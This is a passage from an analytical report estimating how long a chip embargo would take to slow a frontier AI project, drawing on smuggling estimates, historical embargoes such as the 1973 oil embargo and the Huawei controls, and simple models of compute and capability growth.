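Smuggling also takes time to grow. A CNAS analysis found little of it in late 2023, a year after the first chip controls, but Epoch estimates that smugglers moved 159,000 H100 equivalents in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025. Little would therefore get past an emergency cutoff in its first months unless smugglers already had routes to the target, as they now do to Chinese buyers.

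Resale through third countries is another source of supply. In March 2026, American authorities arrested a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two colleagues. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes the allegation that they sent servers to China through Taiwan and Malaysia, using forged documents and dummy equipment to fool auditors. Prosecutors put the value at $2.5 billion. Taiwan began its own crackdown in May, according to OECD's *Taiwan Cracks Down on Smuggling of Nvidia AI Chips to China* (2026).

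Renting chips abroad is faster, since no hardware has to move. Epoch's smuggling estimate doesn't include this remote access. American rules generally allowed it until the Commerce Department restricted it in November 2026. A project that lost its chip deliveries could rent computing power in another country within days, perhaps through a shell company. Once the cloud provider worked out who the customer really was, it could cut off access just as fast.

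### When the home government gives the order

The delay is shortest when the project's own government wants the cutoff. The US government could stop an American lab from getting new chips by dealing with perhaps a dozen chip designers, server makers and cloud companies, nearly all of them American. TSMC makes AI chips mostly to those designers' orders, so the government would not need to persuade it separately. The Chinese government would have a similar advantage over a Chinese project, because it owns much of China's chip industry.

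The June order to Anthropic gives a lower bound of one day, as the company complied in less than five hours. Two weeks is a plausible middle value for a chip cutoff, which involves more firms and requires officials to check that nobody is still delivering. The upper value is two months, in case some companies go to court or the lab has data centers in countries that are slow to help. These figures assume the government already has the legal power to act. If it needs a new law, the time to pass it counts as part of the decision delay.

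### When it objects

If the project's government opposes the cutoff, it can punish the suppliers. According to IO+, China adopted decrees this year under which foreign companies could face heavy penalties for breaking contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. A supplier may then have to break one country's law to obey another's. The project's government can also withhold its own goods. China refined 85 percent of the world's rare earths in 2021, as CSIS noted when Beijing was considering new limits on refining technology.

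The United States is better placed than anyone else to overcome such resistance. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* says the 2022 controls relied chiefly on American equipment because chip factories almost everywhere depend on it. The House Select Committee argues that Washington could already use this dependence to ban foreign toolmakers' sales to China, though Washington has exempted Japan and the Netherlands. In an emergency, it could drop the exemption instead of waiting for allied parliaments to act, but this would cause a serious quarrel with those allies.

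A foreign coalition against an American project would have no such shortcut. Taiwan could do the most damage of any single country by stopping TSMC's exports, so the formula gives a very short delay if Taipei is willing. But Taiwan depends on the United States for its defense, and TSMC depends on American machines. The Dutch could stop supplying new lithography machines, but chip deliveries would not be affected for a long time. The Koreans could withhold memory, but Micron would remain as a supplier. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, leave open how international a halt to AI development must be and how quickly it must reach that point.

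If the home government opposes the cutoff, the low estimate for bringing in other suppliers is three weeks, based on the Iraqi embargo. Six months is a reasonable middle estimate, within the five to eight months that the MATCH Act would allow. The high estimate is 23 months, the time the Dutch took to extend their rules to older immersion machines.

| Who imposes the cutoff | Short | Middle | Long | Growth during the delay if capabilities double every 4 months |
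|---|---|---|---|---|
| The project's home government | 1 day | 2 weeks | 2 months | under 1 percent, 8 percent, 1.4× |
| Foreign governments, against its wishes | 3 weeks | 6 months | 23 months | 13 percent, 2.8×, 54× |

The foreign range applies mainly to cutoffs that Washington leads or tolerates. If Washington were protecting the project, the cutoff might never attract enough suppliers.

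## How long after a cutoff does the target feel the shortage?

Once enough suppliers have stopped delivering, the target relies on its stocks, goods already in transit and whatever it can get elsewhere. How long these last has varied widely. Honda cut car production 23 days after China blocked exports of a cheap kind of chip, while Huawei had enough chips for some of its products to last more than a year. Most of the difference comes from how much the target had in stock, how much warning it got and who would still sell to it.

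### The run-down formula

Let K be the target's stock, measured in months of normal use, and a the share of normal use that it can replace from other sources. The run-down time is then

t₄ = K / (1 − a)

A company with six months of stock that can replace a third of what it uses lasts 6 / (2/3) = 9 months. If it can replace half, it lasts a year. If it can replace everything, it never runs out, however small its stock. Goods in transit count as stock if the suppliers let them arrive.

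The company can also make its stock last longer by using less. If it cuts its use to a share u of normal, the formula becomes K / (u − a). The company in the example would last 18 months instead of nine if it cut its use by a third, because the stock would then cover only a third of normal use instead of two-thirds.

Replacements usually take time to arrive. If the company finds none for the first three months and then replaces a third of its use, a six-month stock lasts 7.5 months. If replacements grow steadily from nothing to full supply over R months, the company needs R/2 months of stock to avoid a shortage. Two months of stock would therefore cover a four-month switch to new suppliers.

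Most products need many parts, and production stops when the first essential part runs out. The formula therefore has to be applied to each essential part separately, and the shortest result is how long production can continue. A company with a year's supply of almost everything may still have to stop within weeks if it is short of one essential part.

### Two surprises for carmakers

In early April 2025, China responded to American tariffs by requiring export licenses for seven rare earth elements and the magnets made with them. Magnet exports halved that month because companies struggled with applications that sometimes ran to hundreds of pages, according to Shepardson's *US Auto Plants Shut Down on Reduced China Rare-Earth Shipments*. Ford closed its Explorer plant in Chicago for a week in May. Autocar Professional's *Suzuki Halts Swift Production in Japan as China Restricts Rare Earth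 Exports* reports that Suzuki stopped making the Swift on May 26, about seven and a half weeks after the controls began.

These stoppages came sooner than the formula suggests. *China's rare earths controls* (2025), a news report reposted on an investors' forum, put magnet inventories at three to six months. If half the normal supply kept arriving, those stocks should have lasted six to 12 months. But some companies and parts have much smaller reserves than the industry average, and licenses probably went to some buyers and not others. A Ford factory was idle within eight weeks, and on June 13 the company's chief executive, Jim Farley, still described the magnet supply as "hand-to-mouth" in Bloomberg's *Ford CEO Says Rare Earth Supply Is 'Day to Day'* (2025).

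A dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, caused a shortage even faster. Nexperia makes simple chips that control currents in cars and packages most of them in China. The Dutch government took control of the company on September 30, 2025, and Beijing banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations on October 4, according to CarPro. Honda halved output at its Ontario plant on October 27, according to Caixin Global (2025). Honda shut its Mexican plant the next day, according to Transport Topics.

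Carmakers had enlarged their chip stocks after the pandemic shortages. They still feared stoppages within a month and expected to need several months to switch suppliers, according to Bloomberg's *Carmakers Push to Secure Chips as China Trade Spat Escalates* (2025). Nissan had enough chips to last until the first week of November, according to *China Block on Nexperia Chip Shipments Hobble Global Carmakers*, and Mercedes-Benz had enough for the short term. The same cutoff thus reached one carmaker after three weeks and left others with at least a week or two more.

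Carmakers keep small stocks on purpose, because just-in-time production, in which parts arrive shortly before the factory needs them, saves storage space and money as long as deliveries never stop. Some suppliers to the AI industry also hold little stock, but because demand is so high. Kim's *AI spending surge could trigger unprecedented memory chip shortage, KB Securities warns* reports a brokerage estimate that Samsung and SK Hynix had less than 10 days' worth of memory chips in stock in the third quarter of 2026. A customer that lost its deliveries couldn't expect to find much spare memory at another maker.

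Ending a cutoff does not immediately end the shortage. After Beijing agreed to allow exports of Nexperia's chips again, the company's headquarters and its Chinese unit were still disputing payment, and headquarters had stopped sending the unit the wafers it needed, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis.

### Oil in transit and oil in store

Arab oil producers stopped shipments to the United States during the October 1973 Arab-Israeli war, and the embargo was in force by about October 20. More than three weeks later, on November 13, the congressional analyst Lindahl (1973) reported in *The Arab Oil Embargo and Its Impact on Winter Fuel Shortages* that the country had not yet felt its real effects, because oil loaded before the embargo was still at sea. The Suez Canal was closed, so a tanker took roughly five weeks to sail from the Persian Gulf around Africa to the American East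 Coast.

Lindahl's report has enough numbers to estimate how long American fuel stocks would have lasted. In November, companies had about 204 million barrels of heating oil and diesel, and officials wanted to keep at least 100 million in reserve. Winter demand was about 4 million barrels a day, so the usable stock equaled about 26 days of normal use. Lindahl thought a shortfall of around 25 percent was most likely. Covering that shortfall from the usable stock would have emptied it in 26 / 0.25, or just over 100 days, by late February 1974. The embargo ended in March. The estimate leaves out changes in demand over the winter, but it suggests that an embargo of a few months was about long enough to use up the stock above the reserve.

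The United States could not have quickly replaced the lost oil from its own fields. In July 1973, it imported just over a million barrels a day directly from the Middle East. American fields could add only about 100,000 barrels a day immediately and 250,000 after 90 days, about a quarter of the loss. Adding 445,000, still less than half the loss, would have risked damaging the fields.

Lindahl showed that the loss could reach about 18 percent of American demand, counting both direct and indirect imports. Americans had first expected a minor loss, because Middle Eastern oil met only 2.5 percent of their needs in 1972. But direct imports had since grown a lot, and the United States also imported Arab oil indirectly, by buying fuel that refineries in Europe and the Caribbean made from it. A target may not know which of its suppliers depend on the country cutting it off, and that country may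 not know either.

The embargo's share of the damage is disputed. CSIS's *The Arab Oil Embargo* links the embargo to a loss of about 2.5 percent of the American economy and to the recession of 1973–1975. But Resources calls the selective embargo "largely symbolic" and attributes the harm to a separate decision by oil producers to raise prices, which at least tripled the real cost of a barrel. The second account is more convincing, because oil is easy to redirect. If Saudi Arabia won't sell to an American buyer, the buyer can take Venezuelan oil that would have gone to Europe, and Europe can take the Saudi oil. Cuts in total production hurt all buyers, including those the embargo doesn't target. AI chips are harder to redirect if all of the few firms that make them refuse the same customer.

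The 1941 embargo on Japan shows that a target may react to a cutoff long before it runs out of supplies. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, President Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States on July 26 and restricted oil exports on August 1. His order stopped motor fuel and aviation oil but allowed other petroleum products in their usual prewar quantities, according to a United Press Association newspaper report, *Embargo on Oil*. Dean Acheson, a State Department official, turned this into a total ban by refusing to let Japan pay with its frozen dollars, and Roosevelt let the ban stand when he returned to Washington, according to The Globalist's *The Day That Lives in Infamy*.

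Japan lost nearly 90 percent of its imported oil but had enough to last three years of peace or a year and a half of war, according to EBSCO. It had kept buying for a year after Washington introduced export licenses in July 1940. According to a U.S. State Department paper from the following months, the department had approved about 22 million barrels of crude for Japan since licensing began.

A document at JACAR, a Japanese archive, shows that Japan's war minister was already urging students to save fuel on September 12, six weeks after the embargo. Military planners concluded that Japan would need to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies by the end of the year. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on December 7, eighteen weeks after the oil order. According to an earlier U.S. State Department memorandum, Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union had made a Japanese move on the East Indies less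 likely for the time being.

Japan had enough fuel for a year and a half of war, so no shortage forced it to act in December. But each month of waiting used up fuel it would need for fighting, which gave its leaders a reason to move while stocks were still high. The target of a supply cutoff has the same incentive and may take its most dangerous step well before it runs short.

### What Huawei did with its warning

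In May 2019, the United States put Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, on its Entity List, so American firms needed a license to sell to it. They lobbied for and won a 90-day reprieve. TSMC, which made the chips Huawei designed, could keep supplying them for another year.

The Commerce Department closed this route on May 15, 2020, but gave TSMC 120 days to complete orders placed before that date (Fortune, 2020). In August, the department extended the ban to almost any chip made with American technology. Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly planned to stop selling to Huawei when the rule took effect on September 15 (Chan, 2020, *'A real uphill battle'*). Huawei therefore had 16 months between the first order and the day its main foreign suppliers stopped selling to it.

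It used them to buy chips. TSMC began making more of Huawei's base-station chips in late 2019 and shipped over two million before the deadline, enough to supply Chinese phone networks through at least 2021, according to TechCentral's *Huawei outhustles Trump by stockpiling 5G chips* (2020). Ken Hu, then Huawei's rotating chairman, said in March 2021 that the company had spent a lot of cash on two years' worth of stock, according to Cha's *Despite Semiconductor Chip Supply Shortage*. The market research firm ID Tech estimated the stockpile at nearly one year's supply.

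The value of a warning is easy to calculate. Suppose a target gets w months of notice and can buy m times its normal use in that time. Its stock when deliveries stop is

K = (m − 1)w

To build two years of stock from nothing in 16 months, Huawei would have had to buy 2.5 times as many chips as it used. If a target buys at m times its normal rate during w months of warning and can't replace any of its supply afterwards, it lasts w + (m − 1)w = mw months from the first warning. Each month of notice therefore delays the shortage by m months. If a coalition announces a cutoff three months early and the target can buy at double its normal rate, the shortage is delayed by six months. Chinese chipmakers similarly bought ASML's machines ahead of the Dutch controls.

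Hoarding didn't protect all of Huawei's business. *Huawei's plan to stockpile chips didn't pay off* (Barrett, 2021) reports that revenue grew only 3.8 percent in 2020, which Hu blamed on a shortage of phone chips. In the fourth quarter, which began two weeks after the deadline, revenue fell for the first time on record, according to TechCentral's *Huawei warns of supply chain disruption after growth evaporates* (2021). Revenue then fell from 454 billion yuan in the first half of 2020 to 320 billion in the first half of 2021. Advanced Television's *Huawei's revenues crash* calls this a 38 percent drop, but the drop is 29 percent by its own figures. Sales of consumer products, including phones, fell by 47 percent.

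The two businesses differ mostly in volume. Two million chips could keep a national network program going for a year or more, but Huawei had been selling over 200 million phones a year. Even a rich company would have struggled to buy a two-year reserve of chips for that many phones, and TSMC had other customers to supply. Huawei sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor, and used its remaining chips in far fewer phones. With this rationing, the stock of its own phone chips lasted until 2022, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Huawei has ran out of chips for smartphones*.

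Huawei kept working on a replacement during the shortage. Its *Annual Report 2021* shows research spending of 142.7 billion yuan, the highest in ten years, and a profit of 113.7 billion, partly from the sale of Honor. In 2023 the company launched a phone with a chip made by the Chinese foundry SMIC, and CSIS describes the launch as Huawei's return to the 5G phone business. The cutoff hurt Huawei's phone sales within a few months, and the company took about three years to bring back a comparable product.

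### Russia kept buying

The United States announced controls on chip exports on February 24, 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, and the European Union, Britain and Japan joined within days. TSMC stopped supplying its Russian partners almost immediately, though Taiwan did not formally limit chip exports until June (Carnegie Endowment, 2023).

European exports of the sanctioned goods practically stopped within a few months, according to Re: Russia's summary of customs research. Exports from countries outside the coalition also fell in the spring and summer, perhaps because sellers worried about the sanctions or had trouble getting paid. These exports began to recover later in the year.

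By some measures the recovery was already complete that autumn. Russia imported $2.45 billion of microchips from January to September 2022, up from $1.8 billion in the same months of 2021, according to Ukrinform's *Despite sanctions, Russia increases microchip imports in 2022*. In December, Reuters found active substitute sellers ready to replace the restricted ones, as The Moscow Times (2022) reported. *How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia?* cites Russian customs data showing that imports of the most sensitive items reached almost $300 million that month, compared with $50–150 million a month before the war.

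Other measures look much worse for Russia. KSE Institute (2026), a research center at the Kyiv School of Economics, finds that the value of critical items imported fell by more than half for an extended period, and that the volume probably fell by more. Simola (2023) of the Bank of Finland found in *Latest developments in Russian imports of sanctioned technology products* that most imports of sanctioned technology fell considerably between the first half of 2021 and the first half of 2023, while some rose substantially.

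Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of goods and data. Exporting countries' records miss goods that reach Russia through intermediaries, while Russian customs records include more of them. Higher prices can also hide a shortage in spending figures. If middlemen charged 50 percent more, the 36 percent rise in Russia's spending on microchips would have bought about 9 percent fewer chips. The KSE Institute's longer series is better evidence of a lasting loss, while the customs records are better evidence that the worst of the shortage was over within a year.

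Some of the recovery came from Western companies' own products. KSE Institute's earlier *Russian import of critical components* (2023) found that a group of these products, arriving mainly through China but also Hong Kong and Turkey, had fully recovered in value. In early 2023, Russian imports of critical components were 14 percent lower than in the previous quarter, though better concealment might explain part of the drop.

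Russia's weapons factories may have used stockpiled components to get through the shortage, but it is hard to tell how much they relied on them. A group that examined two Russian cruise missiles in Kyiv concluded that Russia had built them in the two months before December 2022. The factory could still have used chips bought in 2021, although the International Working Group on Russian Sanctions and KSE Institute's *Russia's Military Capacity and the Role of Imported Components* treats the build date as proof that the components did not come from old stocks. Either way, Russia was still building missiles at least seven months after the first controls.

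In the formula, *a* fell sharply in spring 2022, then rose toward 1 as China and others took over the supply. By 2026, China accounted for about 75 percent of reported exports of critical items to Russia, according to KSE Institute. Sanctions that shrink supplies within weeks may therefore take many more weeks to cause a stoppage, and the target can use that time to find another seller.

### Helium and gas in 2026

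On March 2, 2026, during the war with Iran, Iranian strikes forced Qatar's Ras Laffan complex offline and removed about 30 percent of the world's helium supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock*. Chipmakers use helium to cool silicon wafers and have no good substitute for it. South Korea bought 64.7 percent of its helium from Qatar in 2025. That year, Taiwan's chipmakers bought nearly 88 percent of their imported rare gases, which include helium, from Qatar, according to Hsiao (2026) in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*.

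Chipmakers in Taiwan had a few weeks' stock and were starting to see shortages by the third week of the war, according to Tom's Hardware. By late March, less than four weeks after the shutdown, the shortage was affecting output at VAT, a Swiss maker of components for chip factories, and at other companies, according to Jerry Zhang, who runs VAT's Chinese sales, in Reuters' *Helium Shortage Has Started Impacting Tech Supply Chains, Execs Say* (2026).

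The chip plants seem to have kept running. In November, Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, said in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) that she had not heard of any company closing a plant. She doesn't speak for the industry, and a company might reduce output quietly, but a major closure would have been hard to hide for eight months.

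Deccan Herald reported that Korean companies had enough helium to last until at least June and paid extra to get more. By July, the United States had become the largest source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). If replacement supplies grew steadily, a country that had lost 65 percent of its helium and had four months of stock could take about a year to replace the lost supply without running out, since 4 / (0.65 / 2) ≈ 12 months. Korea probably needed far less time.

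Chipmakers gained partly at the expense of other helium buyers. Airgas, an American supplier, told one customer that it would deliver at most half of the customer's normal monthly demand, and spot prices more than doubled, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran War Chokes Off Helium Supply Critical for AI*. *China's temporary helium export ban* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that China stopped helium exports on July 10 to protect its own users. When a gas is scarce, sellers favor customers who can pay, and few can pay more than chipmakers during an AI boom.

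Taiwan's electricity had an even narrower margin. The island had about 11 days of natural gas in storage and got around a third of its liquefied gas from Qatar, according to Atlantic Council's *The Iran war tests Taiwan's energy resilience*. If Taiwan had found no other supplier, its stored gas could have covered Qatar's share for 11 / (1/3), or 33, days. Gas generates nearly half of Taiwan's electricity, and TSMC alone uses almost 10 percent of the island's power, so blackouts might have stopped the world's most important chip factories by early April.

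They didn't happen. The government had secured gas for April and May within weeks. Simorre's *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that the state energy company expected its extra costs to reach about $6.5 billion by June or July. Taiwan also burned more coal, according to Ong's *Taiwan Pivots to Coal Power as War Disrupts Global LNG Market* (2026). Arab 48's *كيف تجنّبت صناعة الرقائق في تايوان أخطر أزمة اقتصاديّة في تاريخها؟* (2026) attributes Taiwan's escape largely to its wealth, and notes that poorer countries had to ration energy and suspend some factories.

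These cases probably overstate how well a target would cope with a deliberate cutoff. Many sellers still wanted Taiwan's business in 2026, and the American government had no reason to stop them. If every major supplier refused, the target could buy only smuggled goods. But the cases do show that cutting off an input to chipmaking is a slow way to reach an AI project, because the chipmaker first has to use up its helium, and then the project has to use up its chips.

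### What the large datasets can show

Researchers have collected hundreds of sanctions episodes, but mostly to find out whether sanctions change a government's policy. The best-known collection is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott, Kimberly Elliott and Barbara Oegg, whose third edition (2007) covers 174 case studies since the First World War. They gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the target did what the sanctioning country wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They counted a case as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more, and about 34 percent succeeded by this standard.

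In the 1990 edition, successful episodes lasted about three years on average and failures about eight. These averages don't show how soon sanctions began to hurt. The economic damage may have come in the first months, but an episode continues until the target concedes or the sanctioning country gives up, and a government can leave failed sanctions in place for decades because lifting them would look weak.

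The Global Sanctions Data Base is much larger, with 1,325 cases from 1950 to 2022 in one recent edition. It records the types of sanctions, their goals and their success, with success mostly as governments describe it. Because it dates sanctions by year, it can't distinguish the three weeks Honda lasted in the Nexperia dispute from the seven and a half weeks Suzuki lasted under the magnet controls. It is more useful for slow effects. Dai and colleagues used it in *Timing the Impact of Sanctions on Trade* (2021) to follow trade before, during and after sanctions, and found that trade takes years to recover once governments lift them.

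Sanctions often do economic damage without achieving their political goal. The embargo on Iraq stopped nearly all its trade, but Iraq stayed in Kuwait. Japan went to war instead of leaving Indochina. The political scientist Robert Pape reexamined the 40 successes in the 1990 edition and accepted only five, mainly because he attributed many of the rest to military force or other causes. Hufbauer and his co-authors disputed his standards, which counted a case as a success only if the target gave in to most of the demands and no other explanation was credible.

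The quick political results in recent years came from demands far more modest than asking a company to give up the most valuable technology in the world. China's magnet controls began in early April 2025, and by May Washington and Beijing had agreed to temporarily reduce their tariffs. The Dutch government suspended its order over Nexperia in November, less than two months after taking control.

However, a project that runs out of something essential stops whether or not its leaders have changed their minds. The economic lag is therefore the right measure for a supply cutoff, and the low success rate in the sanctions literature is weak evidence about whether a cutoff would work. Politics still matters if the cutoff only slows the project, because the suppliers must then maintain the cutoff for years, at a cost to themselves, while the target looks for other sellers.

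### The lags compared

When targets got little warning, their first factories stopped within three to eight weeks, unless they could still buy a replacement. An AI project that doubles every four months would grow by 13 percent in three weeks and 38 percent in eight. After a long warning, the damage can take more than a year to appear, counting from the first cutoff order. The lags below are counted from the day the goods stopped, not from the first threat.

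| Case | Goods stopped | Warning and stock | First effects | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nexperia chips | October 4, 2025 | little warning; weeks of stock at some carmakers | Honda halves output in Ontario, October 27 | 23 days |
| Rare-earth magnets | early April 2025, partly | little warning; estimated 3–6 months | Ford plant closes in May; Suzuki stops on May 26 | 4–8 weeks |
| Helium for chipmaking | March 2, 2026 | no warning; a few weeks in Taiwan, to at least June in Korea | suppliers to chipmakers by March 29; no known closure of a chip plant by November 6 | under 4 weeks for suppliers; over 8 months for plants |
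| Gas for Taiwan's power plants | March 2, 2026, about a third of supply | no warning; 11 days | higher costs but no blackouts | none |
| Oil to the United States | about October 20, 1973 | cargoes at sea; no strategic reserve | little by November 13; queues at filling stations that winter | 1–3 months |
| Chips to Russia | from February 24, 2022 | some warning; unknown stocks | imports fall in the spring, then partly recover | weeks to months |
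| Chips to Huawei | September 15, 2020 | 16 months; one to two years of some chips | revenue falls in the last quarter of 2020; own phone chips run out in 2022 | under 4 months for revenue; about 2 years for phone chips |
| Oil to Japan | August 1, 1941 | a year of partial controls; 3 years of stock in peacetime | appeal to save fuel on September 12; attack on December 7 | 6 weeks to the appeal; 18 to the attack |

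## How soon would losing new chips slow an AI project?

If chip deliveries stop, an AI project can keep using the chips already in its data centers, so it doesn't run out the way Honda did. Its loss is the difference between the chips it has and the chips it had planned to have. Hardware failures reduce the number of working chips slowly, because most of a fast-growing project's chips are new.

### The planned fleet and the frozen one

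Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the best public figures for one project. It estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. The total grew 17-fold in two years, doubling about every six months. Growth may have slowed a little since. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple the 2025 figure, which means spending doubles about every seven and a half months. But newer chips give more compute per dollar, so the fleet probably grows faster than the spending.

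The world's supply grows more slowly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. OpenAI has therefore been growing partly by taking a larger share of the supply, and that share can't keep rising indefinitely.

The share of its planned fleet that a project still has t months after new chips stop coming online is

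2^(−t/d)

where d is the doubling time of its compute. If d is six months, the project has half its planned fleet after six months, a quarter after a year and a sixteenth after two years. If d is nine months, it still has 40 percent after a year. The faster a project was going to grow, the more an embargo takes from it.

Counting only raw compute may understate what a project loses without new chips. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and the links between chips, suggests that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. A project stuck with last year's chips would miss that extra gain in capacity to run agents, which it would use to automate its research.

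### Chips already on the way

Chips sold before a cutoff can start running months after it. The figures in *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) count chips sold, some of which may not be running yet. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), a chip starts running six weeks to six months after Nvidia sells it, with a median lag of about three months.

Buyers report longer waits, counted from purchase. Futurum Group (2026) surveyed 824 people who make decisions about data-center chips and found that about 62 percent of those buying compute needed four months or more to go from buying a new AI cluster to using it in production. Only 6 percent took less than two months. Many respondents work at ordinary companies, so a leading AI lab and its cloud providers are probably faster.

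The earlier stages also take time. An advanced wafer usually spends three months or more in the factory, and packaging the chips and assembling the servers add several weeks. The whole process, from the first step on the wafer to a running server, therefore takes roughly six months to a year. The effect of a cutoff depends heavily on where it falls in this chain. The following table shows this for a project whose compute doubles every six months, assuming that everything already past the point of the cutoff still reaches the project.

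| What stops | How long the fleet keeps growing | Size of the fleet when growth ends |
|---|---|---|
| Installation in data centers | not at all | 1× |
| Sales of finished chips | about 3 months (1½ to 6) | 1.4× (1.2× to 2×) |
| Work on new wafers | 6 to 12 months | 2× to 4× |

Even if a coalition that controls only the foundry cut off the supply of new chips completely, the project might still quadruple its fleet with chips already made. Stopping shipments of finished servers as well would work much better, but the countries where companies assemble and store them would have to agree.

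Some chips have already arrived and are waiting for electricity. *What are dark GPUs* (Singh, 2026) describes internal emails, first reported by Business Insider, in which Amazon's cloud business expected about $5 billion of Nvidia server racks in August 2026 and around $3 billion a month after that. Amazon kept some racks in warehouses because its data centers lacked power. If a rack costs about $4 million, $5 billion buys some 90,000 chips, which match roughly 230,000 H100s, or 13 percent of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

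The report doesn't show that all these racks are idle, as IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On* notes, and Amazon calls it good practice to keep finished hardware near the sites where it will be installed. The size of the industry's idle stock is much less certain. Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI boom, estimated in September that companies had $200–300 billion worth of chips in storage or without power, according to Infobae's *Amazon guarda en depósitos servidores de IA por USD 5.000 millones* (2026). I would treat his estimate as a guess at the high end.

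Even a much smaller stock would delay an embargo's effect. A company with chips in a warehouse lacks the electricity to run them, so losing further chips wouldn't slow it until it had found power for the ones it already owned. The stock usually belongs to a cloud company, not the AI lab, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute. Their home government could order the cloud companies to leave the chips in storage, but foreign suppliers couldn't.

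### Building a replacement

A project that loses its suppliers can try to build what it used to buy. Epoch AI has estimated how long each kind of expansion takes:

| Step | Lead time |
|---|---|
| Renting chips from a cloud company | almost none |
| Buying tens of thousands of chips | about 6 months |
| Building a data center | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years |
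| Greatly expanding an existing chip factory | about 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

These are normal commercial lead times, and an emergency can shorten some of them. Elon Musk's xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days, though a project of that size typically takes one to two years. Expanding a chip factory is harder to speed up. It takes about two years, partly because ASML needs 12 to 18 months to deliver the machines. A project under embargo would probably not get them at all.

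The same lead times make an embargo on chipmaking equipment almost useless in an emergency, because a foundry's new machines wouldn't have produced chips for at least two years anyway.

Epoch AI also argued that each tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year to its lead times, so compute growth should slow even without an embargo. If so, the planned fleet in the example is too large, and an embargo would set the project back less than the halving rule implies. The evidence so far is weak. Growth in quarterly additions dropped from about sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold since, and Epoch AI finds signs of a further slowdown that are not statistically significant. But the computing power of the largest single AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count.

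### Why progress doesn't drop on the first day

A project with a quarter of its planned chips won't necessarily make a quarter of its planned progress, so estimating the slowdown requires a model of how compute turns into capability. Forecasters used one such model to study a much harsher loss, a tenfold cut in R&D compute, and its first step is also useful for studying an embargo.

The model measures capability by *effective training compute*, E. This is all the computing a project has ever spent on training, with each operation weighted by how efficient the software was when the project ran it. Let T be the training compute the project spends per year and S the efficiency of its software today. E grows by T × S a year, so the rate of progress, meaning the proportional growth of E, is

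g = T × S / E

An embargo stops T from growing but does not change T, S or E on the first day, so progress continues at the old rate at first. Progress slows later because E keeps growing while T does not, so the same training adds proportionally less.

We can work out how quickly this happens. Suppose compute was quadrupling every year and software efficiency was rising 3.5-fold a year, an estimate from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). Then E was growing 4 × 3.5 = 14-fold a year. If software keeps improving at that pace after T freezes, E has grown after t years by a factor of

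1 + (ln 14 / ln 3.5) × (3.5ᵗ − 1)

That is about 6.3 after one year. A project growing 14-fold a year would reach this level in 8.3 months, so a year without new chips puts a project about 3.7 months behind.

Software probably wouldn't keep improving as fast, because the project runs its software experiments on the same chips. The second case in the table below assumes that research effort also stays fixed while new ideas get harder to find, at a rate the next part explains. Software efficiency then only about doubles in the first year.

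| Time since chips stopped coming online | Planned growth in E | Growth if software keeps pace | Growth if research effort freezes | Progress lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.7× | 2.8× | 2.7× | 1.3–1.5 months |
| 12 months | 14× | 6.3× | 5.0× | 3.7–4.7 months |
| 24 months | 196× | 25× | 11× | 9–13 months |

If suppliers stop selling chips but the ones already sold keep arriving, the times in the table should be counted from about three months after the cutoff order. A year after the order, the project would be only two or three months behind its plan.

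This slow response is the main reason to doubt that a chip embargo alone could stop a project that is already close to automating its research, though an embargo might still be valuable over two or three years. The result also depends on software progress continuing without new compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* presents a theory under which an embargo would do more, because halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of METR's time horizon. If that held at zero compute growth, the horizon would stop growing.

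The paper tests part of this theory by comparing models of different sizes in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. In both families, the time horizon rises with training compute in the same way, which supports the link between compute and capability. But the comparison can't show whether software research would stall in a lab whose compute had stopped growing. A lab where agents do most of the research might find other ways to improve its software.

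### What a tenfold cut would do

The tenfold-cut estimate is based on the AI Futures Project's model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the model as a way to predict when AI will reach milestones such as the *automated coder* (when coding is fully automated) and superintelligence (when AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks).

The forecasters compared how long two projects would take to get from the same milestone to the next one. One freezes its compute and staff when it reaches the first milestone. The other loses nine-tenths of its R&D compute at that milestone, then freezes its staff and remaining compute. The forecasters assumed that the second project cuts its experiments, automated researchers and training runs in equal proportion.

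On the day of the cut, T falls tenfold while S and E stay the same, so by the formula for g, progress falls tenfold too. It then partly recovers. Let h be the growth rate of T × S. The rate of progress changes according to

dg/dt = g × (h − g)

so g rises whenever it is below h. With T frozen, h is simply the growth rate of software, and that falls by less than ten because researchers with a tenth of the compute still get more than a tenth of the work done. Progress climbs back until it matches the pace of software.

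That pace depends on research effort, R, and on how much software the project has already improved:

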